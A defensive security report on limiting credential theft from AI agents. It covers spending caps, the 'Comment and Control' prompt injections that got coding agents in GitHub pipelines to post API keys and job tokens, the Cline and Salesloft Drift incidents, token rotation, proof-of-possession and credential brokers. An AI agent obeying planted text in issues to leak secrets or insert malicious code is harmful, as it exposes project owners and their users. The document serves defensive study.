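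With a rate limit, the amount a thief can spend depends partly on how long the stolen key works. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains how customers can cap monthly spending and requests per minute for one group of users or one project. If C is the amount left under the monthly limit, r is the highest rate of spending the rate limit allows, and W is the exposure window, the thief can spend at most the smaller of C and rW, ignoring monthly resets and enforcement delays.

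If the spending rate r is $100 an hour and the monthly limit C is $5,000, a thief with a single 15-minute token can spend at most $25 before it expires. A thief who uses an SSH key to keep renewing the token for 21 days could spend $50,400 if the monthly limit didn't stop them at $5,000.

The same limit applies if injected instructions make an agent waste money through its own valid key, because the provider counts requests regardless of who caused them. The limit offers no comparable protection for data. If the ticket tracker doesn't charge per request, a thief with the ticket agent's key can copy every customer's complaint without spending anything.

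## Secrets taken from coding agents in build pipelines

The METR intruder had to find an app with a broken login before they could give its agents instructions. If a public software project uses an agent to read bug reports, anyone can give that agent instructions by filing a bug report.

### How a stranger's text reaches a pipeline's secrets

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, where outsiders can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Either can start a job in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating work such as testing and publishing code. According to Microsoft, the machine that runs the job may hold secrets including third-party API keys, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and GitHub's own job token. A stolen publishing token is especially dangerous because the thief can use it to send malicious code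 to the project's users, as happened to the coding agent Cline.

A conventional pipeline job follows a fixed script, so the wording of an issue rarely changes what the job does. Maintainers now use language models in these jobs to label issues, review pull requests or write code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes some agents that run with a command shell and the job's environment variables, which often include secrets. If a stranger's text causes such an agent to copy a secret into a public comment or log, the stranger can read it there. Most agents also receive the raw text of an issue, which can include comments that GitHub hides from people viewing the page.

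Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for these jobs, under which each job may have at most two of three things: text from untrusted people, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An automated code reviewer easily ends up with all three, since it reads outsiders' changes, needs a key to call its model and has to post its comments.

Splitting the work into steps doesn't always solve this. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted components for GitHub jobs, describes attacks that pass through an agent's output into a later script. If that script holds the secrets and uses the agent's output without checking it, the attacker may still reach them.

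### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks of this kind on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University had helped him test them. He named the method "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers through which attackers direct hacked computers, because here GitHub itself carries both the instructions and the stolen secrets. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account, which includes these results:

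| Product | Where the attacker wrote | What leaked | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and job token | Pull request comment and job log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | Public issue comment |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including a job token and a Copilot token | File in a pull request |

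The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's products could start automatically. For Copilot, a person had to assign the issue to the agent, but that person could not see the hostile part of the issue. GitHub had given Copilot three protections that the other two lacked. It removed secrets from the agent's shell, scanned the agent's changes for credentials and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three. Other programs on the same machine still had the secrets, and the agent needed a connection to GitHub to do its job.

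Guan showed that each attack can work, but he gives no success rates and reports no victims. One of GitHub's defaults makes the attack on Anthropic's reviewer harder than it appears in the table. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project. GitHub doesn't give secrets to jobs that start from a fork's pull request unless a maintainer chooses a trigger that allows it. With an ordinary trigger, a job started by an outsider's pull request would usually have no API key to steal. Issues don't come from forks, so this default doesn't protect an agent that reads them.

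Microsoft observed injection attempts in public repositories. In one, the attacker disguised instructions as a feature request. An agent that handled issues then added malicious code to a documentation page and opened a pull request with the change. If someone had merged it, the page would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. The repository was a fork of a large documentation project, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was using it to test what worked.

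### How the vendors responded

All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, blocked the command Guan had used and paid him $100. Google paid him $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's system prompt, but left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub paid him $500, described the problem as an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

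Guan argued that blocking one command achieves little when other commands can read the same secret, and that a reviewer should have only the tools it needs. He didn't attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, but Microsoft's later findings on Claude Code Action, a related Anthropic product that can also write code, support his argument. Anthropic had removed secrets from its command shell's environment, but a separate tool for reading files ran outside that protection and could still obtain the API key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the tool from opening the system files involved.

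Elad Meged of the security company Novee found more ways to extract secrets from the same product. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole he had reported, and that he learned from each one where to look next. He tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, so users who kept the defaults were probably exposed too. Novee does automated penetration testing, so it has an interest in such findings, but Anthropic paid bounties for them in every round.

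The vendors were also slow to warn their users. When Guan published, none of the three had issued a public advisory or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Projects running older versions therefore had little reason to update or to replace their keys. Disclosure improved with Meged's findings, for which Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10 and Anthropic assigned a CVE, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026).

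Anthropic's main answer is to advise people to use its *Claude Code Security Review* only on trusted pull requests. It warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before jobs run for outside contributors. But strangers' code is where a project would most want a security review, and approval depends on a busy maintainer noticing the hostile text, some of which may be hidden.

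### The stolen credentials after a minute, an hour and a month

Guan's attack on Anthropic's reviewer put an API key and a job token in the same public comment. The API key was static, but GitHub creates a new job token at the start of every job and disables it when the job finishes. On GitHub's own machines, a job can run for at most six hours, so the token lasts no longer than that. On a project's own machines, a job can run for five days, but GitHub renews the token for only 24 hours.

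Suppose a review job takes ten minutes and a thief copies both credentials halfway through:

| Time since theft | Static model API key | Job token |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | The thief can run models at the owner's expense | The thief can read or change the repository, within the token's permissions |
| One hour | The same | The token has expired, but any changes remain |
| One month | The same, unless someone has revoked the key | The token has expired, but any changes remain |

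After a month, other people may have the API key too, since anyone who finds the old comment or log can try it. Deleting the comment doesn't disable the key. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow, with alerts for use from new network addresses. That makes a leak easier to trace and lets the owner revoke one key without stopping every other job. A hard spending limit on that key's project would also help, for the same reasons as at METR.

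An attacker may have much less than five minutes to use a stolen job token. Anthropic's reviewer posts its comments after the agent has finished, when the job may be seconds from ending. A person reading the comment would probably be too late to use the token, but a script watching the page might be fast enough.

However, a hijacked agent may be able to keep the job running, for example with a slow command, so that the token lasts until the job reaches its time limit. A maintainer who expects reviews to take ten minutes can set that limit to fifteen minutes, well below GitHub's six-hour limit.

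### What a job token can do before it expires

A hijacked agent can use the job token directly, and one minute is enough to change code or publish a package. The harm the agent can do depends on the token's permissions.

GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* lists two sets of default token permissions. The permissive set lets the token write to the project's code, issues, pull requests and packages, among other things. The restricted set lets it read code and packages but gives it no access to issues or pull requests. Maintainers can also set permissions for each job. GitHub allows at most read access for pull requests from public forks.

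An attacker with a read-only token can't push code or publish a package. If the project is public, they gain almost nothing, since anyone can already read its code. If it is private, they can copy the code, and a small repository takes only seconds to download.

A review agent needs some write access to post comments. Anthropic's sample configuration gives the job token permission to write to pull requests but only to read code. An attacker with that token couldn't add a malicious change to the code, but could post a false review saying that the change is safe, and a maintainer might believe it. A project can remove this risk by having the agent write its review to a file and a separate job post it, provided the second job treats the file as plain text.

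GitHub also restricts a job token to the repository that contains the job. Most events the token causes don't start new jobs, but events that explicitly request a run do. A token with permission to request a run could therefore start another job, which would receive a fresh token.

These limits cover only the job token. If a maintainer gives an agent wider access, an attacker may be able to use all of it. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a stranger could use GitHub's own Agentic Workflows to get data from an organization's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. The agent must have had access to more than the usual single repository. The attacker stole no credential, so expiry would have helped little.

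A job can also expose its token to an agent that doesn't need it. In many jobs, the step that downloads the project's code also saves the job token to disk so later steps can use it. *GitInject* (2026) tested injection attacks on real AI-assisted workflows. In one test, a pull request led a reviewer based on OpenAI's Codex to find the saved token and disclose it in a comment. The same attack failed against a Claude-based reviewer. It couldn't work against a Gemini-based workflow because the workflow's maintainers had configured the download step not to save the token.

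That setting protects more reliably than a model's refusal, because it still works if the attacker writes a more persuasive message or the project changes models. Later steps that push code would then have to receive the token another way, ideally after the agent has finished.

*GitInject* also recommends letting only project members trigger an agent that answers issues. This would stop attacks that run automatically when a stranger opens an issue, but a member could still invoke the agent on an issue with hidden instructions, as in Guan's attack on Copilot.

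### Exchanging a signed identity for a cloud credential

Jobs that deploy software also need access to a cloud provider. Many projects create a permanent key with the provider and store a copy in GitHub. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity with signed tokens, removes the need to store one. The exchange in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* works like this:

1. A maintainer tells the cloud provider which GitHub jobs to trust and what they may do. This happens once.
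2. When a trusted job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a signed statement that names the repository, the branch, the workflow and often the deployment environment, such as "prod" for the live service.
3. The job sends the identity token to the cloud provider.
4. The provider checks that the token is genuine, was meant for that provider and matches the maintainer's conditions. It then returns a temporary access token.

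In GitHub's example, the identity token expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. Cloud providers often give the cloud token a fixed lifetime, such as an hour, although GitHub describes it as valid for a single job. A stolen copy could therefore still work after a short job ends.

Someone who steals the project's stored secrets a month later finds no cloud key among them. But an agent that can run commands in a trusted job may be able to exchange the job's identity token for a temporary cloud token, or read the cloud token after the job receives it. The maintainer's conditions therefore need to exclude the agent's job. According to ScrambleID's *GitHub Actions OIDC Federation Across Clouds*, the most important control is a condition on the "subject", the part of the identity token that identifies the job. In GitHub's example, the subject names one repository and its "prod" environment.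 An agent that reviews pull requests outside that environment can't get a cloud token if the provider accepts only that subject, but it might if the provider accepts any job in the repository.

Even under GitHub's permissive defaults, a job can't request an identity token unless a maintainer has given it permission. A project can give that permission to its deployment job and withhold it from every job that reads strangers' text.

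The same exchange can replace some model API keys, including OpenAI's. But a reviewing agent needs its model while it reads the pull request, so it would have to run in a trusted job. If hijacked, it could still leak or misuse the temporary token.

An agent without the cloud credential can still harm the live service through the code it writes. If a hijacked agent adds malicious code and a maintainer merges it, the deployment job will present a valid identity, receive a valid token and install that code. A person or an independent test has to catch the change before the job runs.

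## Rotation that failed or came late: Cline and Salesloft Drift

In early 2026, the maintainers of the coding agent Cline still stored its publishing tokens in its build pipeline, although a signed identity can replace a stored key. When they learned that strangers could have stolen the tokens, they tried to replace them all but missed one.

Companies rotate credentials on a schedule, after a suspected exposure, or each time a program uses them. Scheduled rotation limits the damage from thefts that nobody has noticed, and the METR figures showed that how much it helps depends on the interval. Rotation after a suspected exposure has to shut out a particular thief, so acting quickly and replacing every exposed credential matter more. Rotation at each use applies mainly to OAuth refresh tokens. The authorization server replaces these tokens automatically, which can reveal a theft as well as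 limit the damage.

### How to replace a key safely

Suppose the company wants to replace the ticket tracker's static key. A safe replacement has five steps:

1. Inventory: list every program and file that uses the key, find out which account owns it, and note its ID or its last few characters.
2. Issue: create a new key with the same permissions or fewer.
3. Switch over: install the new key everywhere on the list, restart the programs that use it, and watch the tracker's logs until requests with the old key stop.
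4. Revoke: disable the old key at the tracker, not only in the company's own files.
5. Test: send a harmless request with the old key and check that the tracker rejects it.

In a scheduled replacement, the old and new keys can both work for a day or two, which gives the company time to find any forgotten program that still uses the old key before it breaks. After a theft, this overlap would also give the thief more time to use the old key. The company should instead close the route the thief used, revoke the stolen key immediately, and accept that the ticket agent will fail until it has the new key. If the company installs the new key while the route is still open, the thief may steal that key too, which may be how Trivy's attackers kept their access.

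The test is easy to skip because it requires a copy of the old key. GitHub doesn't display a secret after someone saves it, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, displays a full token only when its owner creates it. One solution is to revoke the old token, run the test from a pipeline job that still has the token, and only then overwrite the stored secret.

### The token that Cline missed

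On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent that read each new issue on GitHub and wrote a first response. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, explains that the agent could run shell commands, so a stranger could get it to run code by putting instructions in an issue's title.

The agent's job had no access to the publishing tokens, and its own token could only read the code and write to issues. But it shared a cache (files that jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could plant files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. The attacker's code would then run with access to the publishing tokens.

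Cline's tokens for publishing nightly test versions could also publish its main releases, according to *Clinejection* by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied each token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, Cline released the nightly and main versions of its command-line tool as one package. Khan recommended a separate package for nightly versions, with a token that worked only for that package.

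Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He sent several more messages over the next five weeks, got no substantive answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the agent and began replacing its tokens. It replaced the two marketplace tokens correctly, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

To check their work, the maintainers opened npm's token page for their organization. It showed no active tokens, but the page didn't include the exposed token. Rizwan doesn't explain why. npm ties tokens to individual users, so the token may have appeared only under the account of the person who created it. npm's lists also show only the first and last four characters of each token, so without a record of which token the pipeline uses, it is easy to delete the wrong one.

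On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token. But the old npm token still worked, and Cline could have found this out by making a single request with it.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only changes were a new version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, the agent in Okta's tests. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the compromised version in those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems also download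 packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have received it.

The release did little harm. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service, as Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026). But the thief could have used the same token to publish a version that stole credentials from everyone who installed it.

Rizwan puts the exposure window at eight hours, counting from the malicious release, but the stolen token had worked for longer. Khan found that several of Cline's release jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February, leaving a trace typical of Khan's public tool for attacking caches. If the thief took the npm token then, it worked for at least two weeks, including the eight days after Cline tried to revoke it.

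How the thief got in is less certain than the rest of the sequence. Khan called the issue-reading agent the most obvious route but couldn't confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test of the flaw before he published it, then used the same prompt injection to steal the pipeline's secrets. If that is right, the Cline incident is stronger evidence than the Comment and Control demonstrations, because the planted text led to a real theft and then a malicious release.

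Cline now requires its staff to test that a revoked credential no longer works, instead of relying on a management page. It also removed the shared cache from its publishing jobs and stopped using stored npm tokens.

### npm's limits on publishing tokens

npm had already begun to restrict its tokens by then. In September 2025, the first Shai-Hulud attack spread through npm packages by using stolen tokens. GitHub, which runs npm, responded with *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, under which a publishing token would last seven days. The limit that took effect in October was looser. According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new tokens with write access would last seven days by default, but their owners could choose up to 90.

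GitHub then required existing tokens of the same type to expire by 3 February 2026 (*npm security update*, 2025). On 9 December 2025, it revoked every "classic" token, an older type that often gave broad access to an account (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

The stolen token could still publish on 17 February 2026, so it must have been a newer one. With a 90-day maximum, Cline can't have created it before about 19 November 2025. The limit was therefore in force, and the thief used the token before it expired.

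A seven-day maximum token lifetime would have prevented the release on 17 February. Cline closed the route into its pipeline on 9 February, so even a token that npm issued and the thief stole that day would have expired by the 16th. However, a thief who knew about the limit could have published sooner, and malware keeps running on users' computers after the token expires.

npm's current rules rely less on expiry:

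| Date | Change at npm |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pipelines can publish without a stored token |
| October 2025 | New write tokens last at most 90 days |
| December 2025 | Classic tokens stop working, and a login from the command line lasts two hours |
| May 2026 | Maintainers can require a person to approve each release |
| August 2026 | A token that skips two-factor authentication can no longer create other tokens or add maintainers |
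| January 2027 (planned) | Such a token can no longer publish a version directly |

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, when someone logs in or takes a sensitive action. An automated job can't provide this, so npm lets owners create tokens that skip it. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that before August 2026, a thief with one of these tokens could have created more and kept access after the owner revoked the first. The August change stops this, which makes revocation more reliable but doesn't shorten any token's lifetime.

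npm's trusted publishing lets maintainers publish without a stored token. It uses the same exchange of signed identities that deployment jobs use with cloud providers, and npm accepts a release if the identity token comes from a workflow that the maintainer has named. With trusted publishing in place and ordinary tokens disabled, the thief would have had no usable token on 17 February. But during the attack, the thief's code ran in the nightly publishing job, which npm would have trusted, so the thief could have published a version then.

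A maintainer who sets up trusted publishing also has to disable token publishing, or an old token can still publish. Plate drew this lesson from Cline's case. npm advises maintainers to check that trusted publishing works and then select a setting that disallows tokens.

npm used to allow only one trusted workflow per package, so some projects that published test and main versions from different workflows kept a stored token. npm removed that limit in September 2026. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a release needs to match only one of a package's configurations. One loose configuration therefore weakens the package even if the others are strict.

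Human approval, which npm calls staged publishing, protects against an attacker who is still in the pipeline. The pipeline uploads a new version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub recommends letting trusted workflows stage releases but not publish them. Staged publishing would have given Cline's maintainers a chance to reject version 2.3.0, if they noticed they hadn't created it.

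npm also offers tokens that can stage versions but not publish them. A thief can still do some damage with one. According to npm's *About access tokens*, such a token can mark versions as deprecated and move the labels that point to them. The label "latest" normally determines which version people install, so a thief might point it to an old version with a known flaw.

GitHub has also stopped less trusted jobs from altering the cache that other jobs use, a June 2026 change described in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. This change would probably have kept Cline's issue-reading agent from reaching the publishing tokens, whatever their lifetime.

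### Salesloft Drift and its customers' tokens

The theft at Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, involved an AI chat agent but no prompt injection. The agent, Drift, talks to visitors on the websites of Salesloft's customers and connects to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each customer authorized the connection through OAuth, and Drift stored the resulting tokens.

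Mandiant found that the intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, The Record reports. The intruder later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and stole the customers' tokens there. When CyberScoop reported these findings, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from about 8 to 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. Drift held a working token for each of them, so one intrusion exposed them all without any of them having to make a mistake with its own passwords.

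On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's Salesforce connection, twelve days after the earliest known use and two days after the last. This did not cover all the stolen tokens. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

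The exported data contained more credentials. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thief mainly wanted to find them, and saw searches for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Customers of the internet company Cloudflare, one of the victims, had pasted secrets into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

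Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these other credentials. The thief copied Cloudflare's data between 12 and 17 August, and Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, according to The Record. For at least six days, the thief could have used the 104 tokens while Cloudflare had no reason to replace them. The ticket agent's company has the same problem if customers include passwords in their complaints. If someone steals the agent's key, the inventory has to cover every credential they could have read with it.

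### Replacing a refresh token at each use

Short-lived access tokens would have done little against the attacker who stole Drift's tokens if the stolen refresh tokens still worked. An authorization server can make a copied refresh token much less useful by replacing the token each time it is used. When the agent's software presents a refresh token, the server issues a new access token and a new refresh token, then disables the old refresh token but keeps a record of it.

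Suppose the ticket agent's access tokens last one hour, and a thief copies its refresh token:

1. At 9:00, the agent's software receives an access token and refresh token R1.
2. At 9:20, the thief copies R1.
3. At 9:30, the thief presents R1. The server gives the thief a new access token and refresh token R2, and disables R1.
4. At 10:00, the agent's access token expires, so its software presents R1.
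5. The server recognizes R1 as already used. It can't tell whether the agent or the thief is presenting it, so it revokes R2.
6. An employee has to approve the agent's access again.

This is called reuse detection, and it works in the other order too. If the thief waits until 10:05, the agent's software has already exchanged R1 for R2. The thief's attempt to use R1 then fails and makes the server revoke R2, which cuts off the agent as well.

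The thief may still have a valid access token after the server detects the theft. In the example, that token works until 10:30 unless the server can also revoke access tokens. A thief who renews again at 9:59 would keep access until 10:59. This limits the exposure window to under two hours, rather than leaving it open until someone notices the theft.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires servers to either replace a "public" client's refresh tokens at each use or tie them to a private key. Public clients are programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as an application on a user's laptop. A program on a company's server can usually keep a secret, and OAuth requires it to present that secret together with the refresh token. An intruder who reaches where the tokens are stored may find the secret there too, so replacing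 refresh tokens can still be worthwhile.

Refresh token rotation might have cut the thief's access to each Drift customer from ten days to about two hours, assuming that Drift renewed its tokens every hour and that the thief depended on copied refresh tokens. Hundreds of connections would also have failed within a short time, and Salesloft would almost certainly have noticed. The thief could still have copied a lot of data in two hours, having requested up to 10,000 support cases in a single query.

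Reuse detection works only if the legitimate program uses its refresh token again after the theft. If a thief copies the refresh token of an abandoned chatbot, the chatbot never presents the old token, so the thief's renewals look normal to the server and could continue indefinitely. RFC 9700 also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but that won't stop a thief who keeps renewing. Requiring the owner to approve access again after a fixed date would stop them.

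Reuse detection also misses a thief who can still read the agent's files and copies only the access tokens, as METR's intruder might have done. This thief never uses a refresh token, so the server never receives the same one twice.

False alarms are the main drawback. If the agent's connection drops after the server has issued R2, its software may try R1 again, which looks like theft. The same problem can occur when two copies of an agent share one stored refresh token and both renew it at once. Some providers accept the old token for a short grace period, which avoids many of these failures but also gives a thief a little time to use it. Agents that run many tasks in parallel are safer if one component renews the token and passes access tokens to the others.

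### How sender-constrained tokens work

Sender-constrained tokens make a copied token useless by itself. Fett, Campbell and colleagues define one method in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, which the Internet's standards body published in 2023 as RFC 9449. For the ticket agent's mail access, it works like this:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and can share the public key.
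2. When it requests an access token, it signs a short statement with the private key and includes the public key. The authorization server ties the access token to that public key.
3. For each request to the mail server, the software signs a new statement, called a proof. The proof names the type of request, the web address and the time, and includes a unique ID and a fingerprint of the access token.
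4. The mail server checks that the right key signed the proof, that the proof matches this request and token, and that it is recent. If any check fails, the server rejects the request.

If the agent prints its access token in a ticket, someone who reads the ticket can't use the token because they can't sign a proof. If they also copy a recent proof, they may be able to repeat a request to the same address for a short time, unless the mail server rejects reused IDs. They might also be able to change the request's contents, which the proof doesn't cover.

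For public clients, the authorization server also binds the refresh token to the key. A thief who copied the ticket agent's R1 without the key could not have exchanged it at 9:30.

All of this depends on where the private key is stored. If the agent's software saves it in the same file as the token, a thief takes both, and an agent that can run commands may be able to print both. Hardware that signs proofs without releasing the key is much safer. An intruder who controls the machine could still use the hardware to sign proofs, and might collect some with future times to use later. RFC 9449 lets a server prevent that later use by requiring each proof to contain a recent random value that the server chose.

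The service that receives the token also has to check the proofs, so the ticket agent's company can't add this protection by itself if the mail provider accepts ordinary bearer tokens. RFC 9700 recommends sender-constrained access tokens but doesn't require them.

If Drift's tokens had been tied to hardware keys, and Salesforce had checked for proof that the sender had access to those keys, the attacker would have needed continued access to Drift's systems to use the tokens. Removing the attacker from those systems would then have ended the thefts from every customer at once, even if Salesloft had missed some tokens when it revoked them.

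## A test of keeping keys out of the agent's reach

Sender-constrained tokens protect an agent only if the service that receives them checks for proof that the sender is their rightful holder. A credential broker works without this check, because the service gets an ordinary request with an ordinary key. The broker holds that key outside the agent, so hidden text in an email can't make the agent print the key.

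### How a request passes through a broker

Kenney and colleagues, who traced how a pasted key spreads through an agent's logs and memory, also tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. The vault has a record, called a connector, for each outside service. A connector contains the service's web address, the secret, the request header in which the secret belongs, and a status such as active or expired. If the ticket agent used this broker, creating a ticket would work like this:

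1. The agent's code names the ticket tracker's connector and describes the request. The code has a list of connectors but none of their secrets.
2. The broker runs outside the sandbox, the isolated environment for the agent's code. It checks that the request is going to the connector's address.
3. The broker adds the key and sends the request.
4. The tracker creates the ticket, and its response returns to the agent without the key.

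The check in step 2 is called destination binding. If the agent follows hidden instructions and contacts an attacker's website, the broker doesn't add the tracker's key to that request.

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a similar check for agents that run commands on its servers. The agent's code receives a placeholder instead of the key, and a proxy swaps in the real key only for approved destinations. An attacker who tricks the agent into printing its key gets the placeholder.

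Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company also moved credentials out of its agent's reach. In its earlier design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then have used the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' scope a weak fix, because it meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with them. Claude now calls MCP tools through a proxy, which fetches the credentials from a vault.

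### The two experiments

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments in Corvic's sandbox on 27 September 2026, one with a GitHub connector and the other with a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Each experiment used a fixed set of probes, with expected results decided in advance.

As a positive control, the researchers had code in the sandbox request the calling user's identity from GitHub. The code supplied no key, but GitHub returned an identity, so the vault must have added a key. For negative controls, the researchers called echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and an OpenAI address that requires a different key. No key appeared in the echoes, and OpenAI's server responded that authentication was missing. The positive control matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

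The 16 probes covered seven areas. Five tested whether the vault added the key only to requests for the connector's own host. Ten more, two per area, covered environment variables, files, unrelated websites, cloud metadata, and whether the agent's code could see the key. The last checked that an approved request worked. Programs on a rented machine can often ask a cloud metadata service for a token belonging to the machine itself, which would give an agent a credential without going through the vault.

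All 16 probes had the secure outcome the researchers expected. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none looked like a secret. It also had none of 12 common credential files. Neither metadata service responded within six seconds, which shows that the agent couldn't reach them during the test but doesn't prove that the network always blocks them.

The FRED connector didn't work. FRED expects the key in the web address, but the connector put it in the "Authorization" header, so FRED rejected the request. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure isn't among the 16 results. It still weakens the FRED experiment, because no successful request showed that the vault was adding a key. The GitHub experiment is better evidence that the vault adds a key for one host and withholds it from others.

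Correcting the FRED connector would put the key in the web address, where it is easier to leak than in a header because programs often write full addresses to their logs.

### What the experiments left untested

The researchers tested their own company's product in their own account. They chose the 16 probes by hand, so the test is a useful check for obvious leaks but can't give a failure rate. They also searched for keys by their usual formats and might have missed one in an unusual format.

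The test didn't cover redirects, where one website tells the caller to continue at another address. A broker that follows a redirect with the key still attached could send the key to an attacker. The test also didn't cover attackers who control the approved service itself.

The paper's experiments also didn't include a prompt-injection benchmark, which the paper calls the most valuable next experiment. The omission matters less for key theft, because an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to look for the key if code in the sandbox can't reach it. But the experiments don't show how often hostile text could make an agent misuse a connector.

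In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) compared their own broker with two setups in which the agent held the secret. When they used a prompt to try to make the agent reveal an API key, both of those setups leaked it every time and the broker never did. The design almost guarantees this result, since the agent behind the broker had no key to reveal. The researchers also tried to get each agent to use its credential at a forbidden address. Every attempt failed in all three setups, so the test couldn't show whether the broker reduces misuse. The broker was fast, adding about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request.

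A key can also reach the model through a program's output. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-on packages for agents) from a public marketplace. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the credential leaks they found, because agent software passes a program's printed output to the model. A skill can't print a key that only the broker holds, but an outside service might repeat the key in an error message. CapSeal removes credentials from responses for this reason. Corvic's echo services couldn't test that protection, because the vault never sent them a key.

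### The before-and-after risk scores

Kenney and colleagues also estimated how much the vault reduces eight threats. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
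| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Key sent to the wrong website | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |

The scores are expert judgments by people who work for the vault's maker. The fall from 20 to 8 for stolen tokens doesn't mean that 60% fewer thefts would succeed. The order of the scores is more useful, since the researchers had little reason to exaggerate the risks that their product leaves in place.

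The score for excessive permissions barely changes because the vault doesn't change what a key permits. If the ticket tracker's key can delete every ticket, an agent that can name the connector may be able to do so too. Anthropic's proxy has the same limitation. Keeping a token out of Claude's reach addresses the risk of token theft, but the proxy still acts with whatever permissions the token has.

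*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much permissions matter. A hijacked helper agent with a broad token could perform all 8,100 actions in an invented company. When a broker limited each helper to its assigned task, a hijacked helper could perform 1.5 actions on average. If the broker had only hidden the broad token, the helper could still have requested all 8,100 actions through the broker. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells such controls. They also set the helpers' permissions themselves, so the 1.5 average mostly reflects how small they made the tasks.

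The score for indirect injection falls from 25 to 12 because the attacker can no longer steal the key through the agent. The attacker can still influence which action the agent takes, so this reduction looks optimistic for an agent whose worst possible action is sending or deleting something.

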